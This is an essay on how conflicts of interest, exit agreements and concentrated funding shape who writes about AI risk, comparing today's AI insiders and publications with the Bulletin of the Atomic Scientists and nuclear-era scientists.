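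Wilson argues more broadly that employers and clients affect what experts find reasonable. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his book *Strange Stability*, he says that scientific advisers represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, always recommended more research and development, and dismissed disarmament as unrealistic. He adds that they sometimes served these interests without realising it. Publishers Weekly's review, *Strange Stability*, says more bluntly that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

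The Bulletin printed four replies, all by critics of the article. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) disputes Wilson's reading of several documents. Wilson took a 1960 letter as evidence that Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defence. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. Wilson also quoted from a 1965 report by an advisory panel, but left out an early passage warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". Outsiders can't easily settle these points, because the government has since closed Bethe's papers to researchers.

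Bernstein's best evidence that Garwin did not conceal his work on the system is a letter Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969. In it, Garwin argued against the system, by then renamed Safeguard, and stated on the first page that he had contributed to the concepts it used. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952.

The defence of Bethe is weaker. Bernstein asks why Wilson assumes that Bethe's income from contractors shaped his opinions, but he doesn't deny the income. In *The Secret Hans*, Garwin (2006) spoke openly about the weapons work he and Bethe did in 1951, but that was government work, recalled more than fifty years later. His account doesn't show what readers of *Scientific American* knew about Bethe's clients in 1968. Bethe may well have been sincere, but his readers should still have been told about those clients.

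None of this means that the magazine should have chosen another author. Ralph Lapp, another Manhattan Project physicist, criticised the same plan, and Time's *Nuclear Weapons ABM Dangers* described him as free to speak because he had cut all his ties to government projects. But outside critics also needed people with current knowledge. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account of the campaign, describes how a scientist named Mack wrote to Bethe because he did not know whether a short-range missile planned for a site near Seattle would also be placed near other cities. And advisers who kept quiet left officials free to misuse their advice. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by Joel Primack and von Hippel, uses the same debate as a case in which officials publicly misrepresented what their confidential advisers had concluded.

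Garwin's letter suggests that disclosure can help an author. Senators have a reason to take a man seriously if they read that he helped develop a system and now thinks it won't work. Bethe could likewise have disclosed his clients in one sentence.

### Where AI experts work

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential insiders in defence policy, but said it may take a future historian to establish what is happening today. There are some figures for AI research.

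Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies, but finds that universities produced more of the most highly cited papers than companies did. These figures count graduates, models and papers, so they don't show what share of leading researchers work in industry. They do suggest that academics and company employees know different things. A professor may understand how these systems learn as well as anyone, but most people who have used an unreleased model are company employees.

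The founders' kind of authority therefore carries over only partly to AI. Many people know the technology because they built it, but far fewer have left their employers, and those who do may still have obligations to them.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms of the agreement that OpenAI had been giving to departing employees (quoted in Willison, 2024). It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

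Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had been unaware of the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In the full reply, which appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he took responsibility and said he was embarrassed. But the threat could still keep former employees quiet, because they had no way of knowing that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

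Within a week OpenAI wrote to former staff promising not to cancel vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from non-disparagement clauses. A reader commenting on the blog post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that a majority is not everyone, and suspected that some prominent safety researchers had not received the message. The commenter had no direct evidence, but the suspicion was very hard to rule out because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

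Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that April without signing. According to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Exodus*, Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. He was free to criticise OpenAI but still could not disclose its confidential information.

The atomic scientists faced a similar problem. In an April 1945 memorandum, quoted in an American Physical Society history of physicists' activism, Franck warned that secrecy rules would "become intolerable" if they conflicted with scientists' consciences as citizens. Kokotajlo's colleagues were bound only by a contract, not by wartime law as Franck's were, and OpenAI largely gave it up after a journalist published the terms.

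### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies hold extensive information about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not yet covered by any law.

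They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees had earned.
2. Companies would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Companies would let current and former employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
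4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, as described in the second principle, employees should raise their concerns there first.

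Anyone can sort the signatories by employer in a few minutes using the published list. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic, is counted once, under Google DeepMind.

| Employer and status when signing | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
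| Total | 7 | 6 |

All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. An editor who wanted a named author from this group with experience of OpenAI would have had to choose a former employee, whose knowledge of its models was becoming less current. Endorsements from Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, another well-known computer scientist, helped make up for the missing names.

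The label "formerly OpenAI" does not show where a signatory worked in June 2024 or whether they still held shares. Both matter because a former employee with shares loses money if a warning hurts the company, while one who has joined a rival may gain. We also cannot estimate from thirteen volunteers how many other employees agreed with them or how many refused to sign. One named employee at Google DeepMind is not enough to show that its staff felt freer to speak.

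Two years later, only about a quarter of the signatories on the launch-day list for Pacing the Frontier were anonymous. Senior executives signed that statement, which made signing less risky for ordinary employees, so the smaller share of anonymous signatories doesn't necessarily mean that employees had become braver.

Readers also attributed one person's words to the whole group. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers and said the signatories had announced that they had "lost confidence" in the company's behaviour. That phrase does not appear in the signatories' text, but it closely matches the reason Kokotajlo gave for resigning. An article under his own name would have made it easier to tell his opinion from those of the other twelve signatories.

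### People who resigned to speak

Hinton left Google in May 2023 after about ten years. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and one of the most famous people in his field, so he could leave more easily than a young researcher with a mortgage.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* records that when asked why, he answered "no comment". In September, after the exit agreements had become public, he told the Senate that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do (Saunders, 2024). He attached the "Right to Warn" letter to his testimony. A magazine that had asked him for an article in February might have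 received very little.

Some insiders leave one AI company for a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future, more powerful systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic. His criticism may have been accurate, but an editor who published it in June would have needed to mention his new employer.

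Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up money is fairly good evidence that a person is sincere, and this applies to Kokotajlo too, but it isn't evidence that the person is right. A forecast of extinction needs a supporting argument regardless of its author's finances.

### Company heads as authors

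A chief executive has the most knowledge and the largest stake. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators whether or not others followed, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

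A professor could not have obtained that result with an essay, because professors can't let evaluators into Anthropic. Company heads are the right people to announce what their companies will do, and readers can later check whether they did it. They are much less suitable as the only source on how dangerous the technology is. Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to contribute to their own improvement across the industry. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the records belong to Anthropic and its rivals. He also has an interest in the rules, because any limit on the pace of progress would affect his competitors as well as his own company.

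A magazine could still publish such an essay. It would do more than a company website if an editor first asked for evidence for the main factual claims and printed a response by someone with no stake in any AI company.

### Whom the public trusts

For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents had more faith in scientists' ability than in their motives. While 78% considered scientists qualified to do important research, 57% considered them honest, and only 42% thought they pay attention to other people's views. Although 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public, only about half wanted them to be more involved in making policy. The Franck Report's modest claim to expertise would have suited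 these respondents fairly well.

AI scientists seem to start with a worse reputation. Dror Walter and colleagues used surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science* (2025). Americans rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference was greatest on prudence, because many respondents feared that the work would have unintended consequences. But Americans' opinions of AI scientists depended less on their politics.

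*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working at a company may make people trust it, or people who already trust companies may be more willing to join them. Either way, a magazine that publishes only industry authors will probably present a more favourable view of the companies than one that also publishes academics.

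An editor can't use these surveys to decide which byline to choose, because their respondents didn't compare the same warning from a company researcher, a professor and a journalist. A reader who distrusts AI scientists in general may still believe one who warns against their own product. An experiment that made this comparison would be cheap to run and more useful to a publication than another general survey of trust.

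### Combining knowledge and distance

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A short note below an article could state the author's current employer, any shares or other financial interest in an AI company, any paid consulting in the last few years, and whether an employer reviewed the text. The editor should also ask former employees whether any agreement limits what they can criticise. OpenAI's old agreement would have prevented an honest answer, but a refusal to answer would have given the editor a reason to look further.

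Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, however. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount their advice enough to compensate. Writing for a magazine isn't much like advising on the value of coins, and authors, unlike the anonymous advisers, have their reputations at stake. But the result is a good reason for editors to keep checking an article after its author has declared an interest.

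A magazine needs one expert to check another's work. Bernstein asked the Bulletin who on its staff knew enough about missile defence to judge Wilson's article, and whether anyone had read the archival documents behind it. An AI magazine would face the same questions if, for example, a company insider wrote about a safety test that only a few people had seen. It could pair the insider with an outside researcher as co-author, provided that the outsider saw the evidence and could refuse to sign. The article should make clear which of the two observed what, because otherwise the outsider's name would make the company's claim look more independent than it is.

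Young researchers could also write for such a publication. The MacArthur Foundation's *75 Years Later, Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Continues Expanding Reach* describes the Bulletin's Voices of Tomorrow programme, which looks for young scientists to write about the promise and dangers of technology. One of them was Yangyang Cheng, then a 30-year-old particle physicist. A doctoral student in AI has no shares to lose, but if most graduates go into industry, the student may well be hoping for a job at one of the AI companies. This is also a conflict of interest, though authors rarely disclose it.

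Journalists are the best choice when insiders can't write under their own names. Former OpenAI employees who had signed the exit agreement could not safely have published an article about it, but Piper could read the document, confirm that it was genuine and describe it without exposing her sources. A reporter can also interview people at several companies and compare their accounts. However, sources choose what to reveal, some want to damage a rival, and a reporter without technical training may miss the important part of a test result. The Bulletin already has both journalists and scientists, and Benedict regarded helping scientists to write for a broad audience as its major mission.

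For most articles on AI risk, an editor should be willing to publish insiders who disclose their interests, and assign a reporter to subjects that insiders can't discuss. The decision is harder when an employee's company must approve the article before publication. That may be acceptable for protecting trade secrets or the details of a cyberattack, if the editor tells readers in a note that the company reviewed the text. If the company has changed the conclusions, the editor should reject the article or offer the company the space to write under its own name.

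## Paying for the work and keeping editors in control

An editor can refuse a company's changes only if someone else pays the editor. The Bulletin gets its money from many sources, and since 2008 it has had one board for its finances and another for expert advice. It adopted this design a few years after nearly failing to pay its staff.

### The shortage of 2005

Benedict became the Bulletin's executive director in October 2005. She had spent almost twenty years at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, where she had recommended grants to the Bulletin. She told Mecklin that soon after she arrived, she was about $30,000 short and wasn't sure how she would pay the staff the following month. A former colleague at the foundation told her to phone ten friends and ask each for $3,000, and he gave the first $3,000 himself. She had roughly the full sum within a week.

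It takes little money to influence a magazine in that position. One rich person could have covered the whole amount, and the next time that person disliked an article, Benedict would have had to weigh the article against making payroll. Ten people who gave $3,000 each had much less influence over her.

The shortage of money affected the magazine, though no donor seems to have demanded anything. Printing and posting cost a lot, and the chair of the board urged Benedict to publish online instead. Editors who were committed to print left one by one, and for about three weeks the Bulletin had no editor. Money was only part of the reason for these changes, because Benedict also wanted younger readers and a closer focus on science. But an organisation that can't pay its bills may have to change its editorial staff even if nobody interferes with its articles.

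Benedict then looked for larger and steadier support. MacArthur had promised help before she left, and the Carnegie Corporation and the Lounsbery Foundation also gave money. The University of Chicago provided free offices. NATO gave a grant through a board member who had been the US ambassador to Russia. NATO relies on nuclear weapons for its defence, so the Bulletin was taking money from an interested party long before anyone offered it a grant to write about AI.

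### Two boards and one chief executive

Benedict wanted the 2008 reform partly because the Bulletin needed trustees who would concentrate on raising and managing money. She believes the change helped the finances enormously and gave the Bulletin more scientific authority. The reform also helps independence, because most of the people responsible for raising money have no vote on the Clock.

The reform only partly separated money from editing, because the chief executive still deals with both. Benedict said she was raising money "all the time", and she also appointed Mecklin as editor-in-chief. The present chief executive, Alexandra Bell, thanks the donors in the annual report. The editor-in-chief also consults her and the editorial staff before choosing the new fellows in biosecurity and AI, according to *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026).

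Some of the experts are also donors. Former California governor Jerry Brown, a longtime member of the Science and Security Board, and his wife were top-level sponsors of the 2025 fundraising evening. The physicist Robert Socolow, another longtime member, also supports the Bulletin financially. These gifts are less troubling than one from an outsider, since board members can already give the editors their opinions, but they do mean that the expert board has some part in the Bulletin's finances.

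An AI publication could easily copy the two-board structure. Filling the expert board would be harder, because some of the people the publication would want probably own shares in the companies it covers.

### Where the money comes from now

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a charity with 501(c)(3) status, the main legal category for American charities. It has no owners who could sell it or expect a profit, and it must file a tax return that anyone can read. However, charitable status does not stop a large donor from asking for favours.

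In the financial year ending June 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had revenue of $3.5 million. Individual and corporate donors gave 34% and foundations 19%. Another 12% was money from earlier years that the Bulletin had become free to spend. The magazine brought in only 8%, so subscribers could not fund the Bulletin alone.

A further 23% was the estimated value of donated work. The previous year's accounts, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Annual Report*, list $642,834 of donated work in the form of unpaid articles, almost three times what the magazine earned that year. Experts can afford to write for nothing because a university or institute already pays them. In AI, the employer would often be a company, which would then be subsidising the magazine through its staff's time. A publication that wants articles from doctoral students, or from people who have just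 resigned from a company, will probably have to pay them.

The Bulletin's new foundation support was $4.2 million in 2022, $0.2 million in 2023 and $0.4 million in 2024. Much of this swing comes from accounting rules, which require a charity to record a full multi-year grant in the year the funder pledges it. Even when the Bulletin spread the grants over the years they were meant for, support fell from about $1.6 million to $0.9 million. The 2024 report warned that a major funder had changed its priorities and that the Bulletin would have to replace the money.

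Savings give the Bulletin some protection against this. In June 2024 it had nearly $1.8 million that donors had not tied to a particular purpose, enough to cover about seven months of that year's cash spending. In 2005 it could not be sure of covering even one month. Seven months gives it time to turn down a bad offer and look for another funder.

### What a policy can promise

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists links to a page on editorial independence from its website's main menu. A good standard for judging such pages comes from the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of American newsrooms. It is not the Bulletin's own policy, but other publications have adopted it, including Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn scientific papers. Under Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, the newsroom keeps full authority over its content, maintains a "firewall"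 between coverage decisions and all revenue, and will "cede no right of review" to donors.

The version of the standard that the Jewish Journal prints also allows a newsroom to consider donations for coverage of particular topics, provided that the newsroom keeps control of what it publishes.

That clause allows considerable influence. A donor who never reads a draft can still decide that a magazine will have three reporters on AI companies and one on pandemics. General support avoids this problem because the editor chooses how to spend it. The MacArthur Foundation has given the Bulletin a two-year grant of this kind. Few donors offer such generous terms, though, and an editor who rejected all money for specific topics would have a much smaller newsroom.

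The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has discretion under its contributor contract over whether to accept an article, so neither the author nor the author's employer can insist that it appear. Authors also guarantee in the contract that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing the article.

### The Future of Life Institute's grant

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced a $315,975 grant to the Bulletin for articles investigating how AI developers gain influence and power in politics, the control of information, and military systems. The year-long series began in October, and the Bulletin's newsletter introducing it, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), named the institute as its supporter.

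The Future of Life Institute is a campaigner as well as a funder. It organised the pause letter, in March 2026 commented on the White House's proposals for AI legislation, and has a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI. It also has ties to AI developers. TIME's *Max Tegmark*, a 2023 profile of the institute's co-founder, described Musk, who has his own AI company, as one of the institute's advisers.

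How large the grant looks depends on the comparison. The Bulletin's financial year ended eight days before the institute published the award, so most or all of the money probably belongs to the following year. The last column of this table is therefore a comparison of sizes, not a line from the accounts.

| Compared with | Amount | The grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue, year to June 2025 | $3.5 million | 9% |
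| The same, without donated work | About $2.7 million | 12% |
| Revenue on the 2024 tax filing | $2.2 million | 14% |
| New foundation grants, year to June 2025 | About $0.7 million | 48% |

The tax figure comes from ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes charities' filings. It is lower mainly because tax filings leave out donated services and money recorded in earlier years. The second row probably gives the fairest figure, because donated articles can't be used to pay salaries. The Bulletin could survive losing 12% of its cash revenue, but the investigative project on AI might not, so the editors who cover AI are likely to be under more pressure than any of the first three rows suggests.

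Other funders have given more. Cause IQ, which collects data from tax filings, lists grants of $500,000 from MacArthur and $412,500 from Carnegie. But large foundation grants often cover two years or more. MacArthur's $450,000 award in 2015, for example, ran for 23 months and came to about $235,000 a year. If the Bulletin spends the institute's grant within the year of the series, the institute is paying more per year than MacArthur did then.

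The Bulletin and the institute are also connected through Tallinn, who sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors and co-founded the institute. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Bulletin's 2025 annual report does not mention the institute in connection with him. Sponsors don't edit articles, so the connection doesn't prove interference, but the report could have disclosed it in a few words.

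The strongest evidence of influence would be a grant agreement that let the institute read drafts or approve authors. An email that requested a change the editors then made, or a reporter's account of the editors dropping an article to please the funder, would be nearly as strong. No such evidence has been found, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders rarely see such documents, and nobody seems to have searched seriously for them.

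Readers can examine the articles instead, although these are harder to interpret. A series on the power of AI companies suits a group that wants to restrain those companies, even if every sentence is true. It also suits Mecklin, who had been interested in AI since about 2006 and was publishing on it years before the grant, so an increase in critical articles would not show who wanted them. The absence of certain articles, such as an investigation of the institute's own lobbying, could be more revealing.

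The limited evidence points slightly away from influence. The newsletter that announced the series also carried an article by Jeremy Hsu on how a new US visa fee could damage American AI research, a concern that someone who wants that research to slow down would be unlikely to raise. The Bulletin's highlights of 2025 included the access that Musk's government efficiency team had gained to databases of personal information, so his connection with the institute did not prevent that coverage. The series was due to last a year, and someone could now read all of it, record which companies and policies it criticises, and compare it with the Bulletin's AI articles from the year before the grant.

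The Bulletin's disclosure was good but incomplete. In the December 2025 issue, Mecklin mentioned the institute's "significant funding" but not the amount, which readers can find on the funder's website. The magazine also published a statement that month that AI needs independent voices and that the Bulletin is well placed to be one (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Printing the amount beside each article in the series would have supported that claim.

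### Who pays for the AI publications

Most specialist publications on AI risk are much younger than the Bulletin and depend on fewer funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has supported several of them directly or through a parent organisation. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Publication | Who runs it | Where the money comes from | A conflict to watch for |
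|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit | Grants to the center, including from Coefficient Giving | Its donors take part in the policy disputes it reports |
| AI Frontiers | Its editors, with the Center for AI Safety's support | Mainly the Center for AI Safety | The center's political arm backs legislation |
| Asterisk | A small editorial team | Grants, at first from Open Philanthropy | It covers causes that its early funder supports |
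| AI Safety Newsletter | The Center for AI Safety | Donations and grants to the center | The center reports on its own campaigns |
| Company blogs | The company | Investors and customers | The company sells what it writes about |

The conflicts in the last column are real. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has also advised Musk's xAI for a token salary and no shares. A reader of an AI Frontiers essay on regulation would want to know both facts and wouldn't learn them from the center's name alone.

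Asterisk, a magazine of long essays, has been open about its opinions. In an issue on AI, its editors called the danger from AI "real and plausible" but said that taking it seriously did not mean accepting whatever the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic say. It is useful to know the editors' attitude, but their statement does not cover what a donor may or may not do. A written rule on donors would still apply after those editors had left.

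To see who funds the nonprofit publications, readers usually have to look in two places. They can find the parent organisation or main backer in the publication or on its website, and the donors on that organisation's site or in the donors' own grant lists. Company blogs are simpler because readers don't expect Anthropic's website, for example, to publish an attack on Anthropic, and can allow for that.

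Commercial news organisations also have conflicts of interest. Vox Media, which published Piper's report on OpenAI's exit agreements, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI later the same month. Vox's Future Perfect section, where Piper worked, discloses that deal in its articles on AI. It also tells readers that one of its charitable funders got much of its money from an early investor in Anthropic, and that the funder has no say in the content. These disclosures are only a sentence or two long and appear in the articles themselves.

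### A few donors for many publications

The small number of donors is a larger worry than any single grant. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. If the same donor supports the researchers, the policy staff and the journalists who report on them, all three groups have a reason not to offend it.

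Donors can have this effect without giving orders. They naturally choose editors who share their concerns, and those editors hire people they find sensible. The editors of each publication may honestly print what they believe, but the same warning from four such publications would be weaker evidence than if their editors had started from different assumptions. A donor's troubles also affect many organisations at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, which had become one of the largest donors to AI safety, stopped paying grants within days.

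Several of these donors are also connected to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in it early, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, nearly all of which depends on the company's value. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the budgets of future publications on the subject may depend on the success of one of the companies they cover.

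Defenders of the donors reply that few others were willing to pay. Advertisers have little interest in articles about extinction, governments were slow to take up the subject, and money from AI companies would create a worse conflict of interest. The nuclear field had the same problem. The MacArthur Foundation was one of its largest private funders for decades, and when it announced in 2021 that it would end its nuclear grants, other organisations struggled to replace the money. The donors also disagree with each other. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence for now, while others have invested in a company trying to build very powerful AI.

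This reply works against people who dismiss an article because of who funded it, since a donor's support doesn't make an argument worse and a small field has to get its first funding from someone. But it doesn't adequately address the worry that many publications depend on the same few supporters. Donors do disagree with one another, but nearly all of them believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A publication funded by people who doubt this would add more variety than another one funded by people who believe it.

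A new AI publication could build a mix of donors like the Bulletin's only slowly, because that mix depends on a famous name, many individual supporters and decades of relations with foundations. A new publication typically starts with one grant, but it can ask for two or three years of general support and use that time to find other funders. It should probably avoid relying on any one donor so heavily that losing that donor would close it, even if this means growing more slowly.

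### Signs of trouble, and how to check

A reader who follows a publication for a few years may notice some of the following:

- One donor's share of the budget keeps growing while the savings shrink.
- The publication investigates most organisations in the field but never its own funders.
- It names the funder when a series starts and leaves the name out of the later articles.
- An editor leaves soon after a dispute over an article about a donor, and nobody will explain why.
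- The publication announces that it is independent but won't say whether donors can see drafts.

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. Small publications lose editors for many reasons, and a funder may not have done anything worth investigating.

Tax filings are a good place to start. Charities must list business transactions, loans and grants involving insiders, such as officers and their families, on a form called Schedule L, according to ProPublica's entry on another charity, *Foundation For Nuclear Studies*. An ordinary grant from an outside organisation would not normally appear on that form, even if one of the organisation's founders held an honorary post like Tallinn's. Public copies of most charities' filings also omit donors' names, so it helps to look up the funder's filing, which must list its larger grants to American organisations.

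Annual reports are more useful when read as a series, because one large pledge can distort a single year's figures. An auditor's approval means that the accounts are sound, but auditors don't check whether a donor pressured an editor.

Searching the publication's archive for its main funder's name takes longer but may be more informative. The search will turn up any critical articles, and the reader can check whether they deal with something the funder cares about or with trivia. A reader who finds none can ask the editor which published article the funder liked least, since an editor with real control should be able to name one.

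## Publishing when the experts disagree

Editors who answer to no funder still have to decide what to print when qualified people contradict each other. AI experts broadly disagree about whether the gravest danger exists at all. The Bulletin's founders seem to have had an easier job because nuclear physicists quarrelled over policy but agreed on what a bomb does, although they were less united than that makes them sound.

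### How far the nuclear experts agreed

After Hiroshima no physicist doubted that one bomb could destroy a city, but they were less sure that a hydrogen bomb could be built. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The United States set off the first such device three years later.

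Experts also argued about fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions. An American test in 1954 contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Lapp, the physicist who later criticised missile defence, explained the danger in the Bulletin months before the Atomic Energy Commission published its own account. Scientists then disagreed for years about the harm from small doses of radiation. In a televised debate in 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling argued that fallout from tests would cause cancers and birth defects, and the physicist Edward Teller replied that nobody had shown such small doses to be harmful.

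The dispute over nuclear winter is the closest parallel to the one over AI, because it also concerned human extinction. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and freeze the continents, and a companion paper by biologists did not rule out human extinction. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better climate model and found much milder cooling. Several studies since 2007 have again predicted severe cooling lasting years, while a team at Los Alamos has disputed how much soot would rise high enough to cause it.

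Old extinction warnings still affect how people hear new ones. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a column in The American Conservative, describes nuclear winter as one of several apocalypses that never arrived, and gives this as a reason to doubt the AI researchers. That is a little unfair to Sagan, who was forecasting the effects of a nuclear war that has not happened.

The nuclear disputes were easier to publish because a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe whichever side was right. Even if Thompson and Schneider were correct, such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people, so an editor could print both sides without making readers doubt the danger. AI has no equally large harm that everyone accepts. A reader persuaded by the sceptics may reasonably conclude that the main problems are fraud, bias and false information.

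*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares people who work on AI's present social harms with people who work on keeping future systems under control. It argues that one root of their disagreement is how likely they think uncontrollable agents are. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.) Researchers who work on control generally expect such agents to become possible if development continues, while those who work on present harms consider them very unlikely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. As a result, the two groups disagree about how to divide research money, which rules are proportionate, and even whether the other side is sincere.

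Eminence can't settle the question, because eminent researchers disagree. In the week of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton and Bengio were alarmed, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, asked why anyone would slow down knowledge and science. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave roughly a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and more than a third gave at least 10%. Most of the researchers they invited did not reply, and the figures are three years old, but they suggest that opinion is widely spread rather than split into two equal blocks, and that many researchers think extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about.

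### How the Bulletin has edited the dispute

Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, covered the 22-word statement on the day of its release. Goudarzi (2023) reproduced its text and named its best-known signatories, then contrasted "obvious effects" of AI, such as misinformation and bias, with "hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities". She asked why people who feared their own technology kept releasing it. She quoted only one individual, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft and other practices. The article included no signatory's explanation for signing.

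Goudarzi's questions were fair, but she mixed reporting with her own opinion. She wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "aren't very good at innovating" and predict text without understanding it. That opinion was defensible in 2023, although many signatories were worried about future systems rather than the ones on sale. It is harder to defend now. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), people were using AI on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and scientists had designed new viruses with its help. Goudarzi's article has no later note about this.

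A week after the article, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) asked Mecklin what he thought of the statement. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), he replied that Goudarzi had simply reported it and mentioned that there were differing "takes". That understates the article, which plainly doubted the signatories' candour. More usefully, he said that the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always offered a variety of views on every subject, some of them conflicting. He gave the example of a Newsweek article, co-written by the Bulletin's chief executive, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". He added that the Science and Security Board had discussed the experts' differences over whether and when superintelligence might arrive.

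The Bulletin looks for a variety of views across its articles, not within each one. In June 2023, two weeks after Goudarzi's report, its newsletter introduced an article on regulation with the remark that nuclear weapons and AI could both destroy the world (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). This policy works for subscribers who read everything, but someone who finds a single article through a search engine gets one side and has no way of knowing that the other exists unless the editors link to it.

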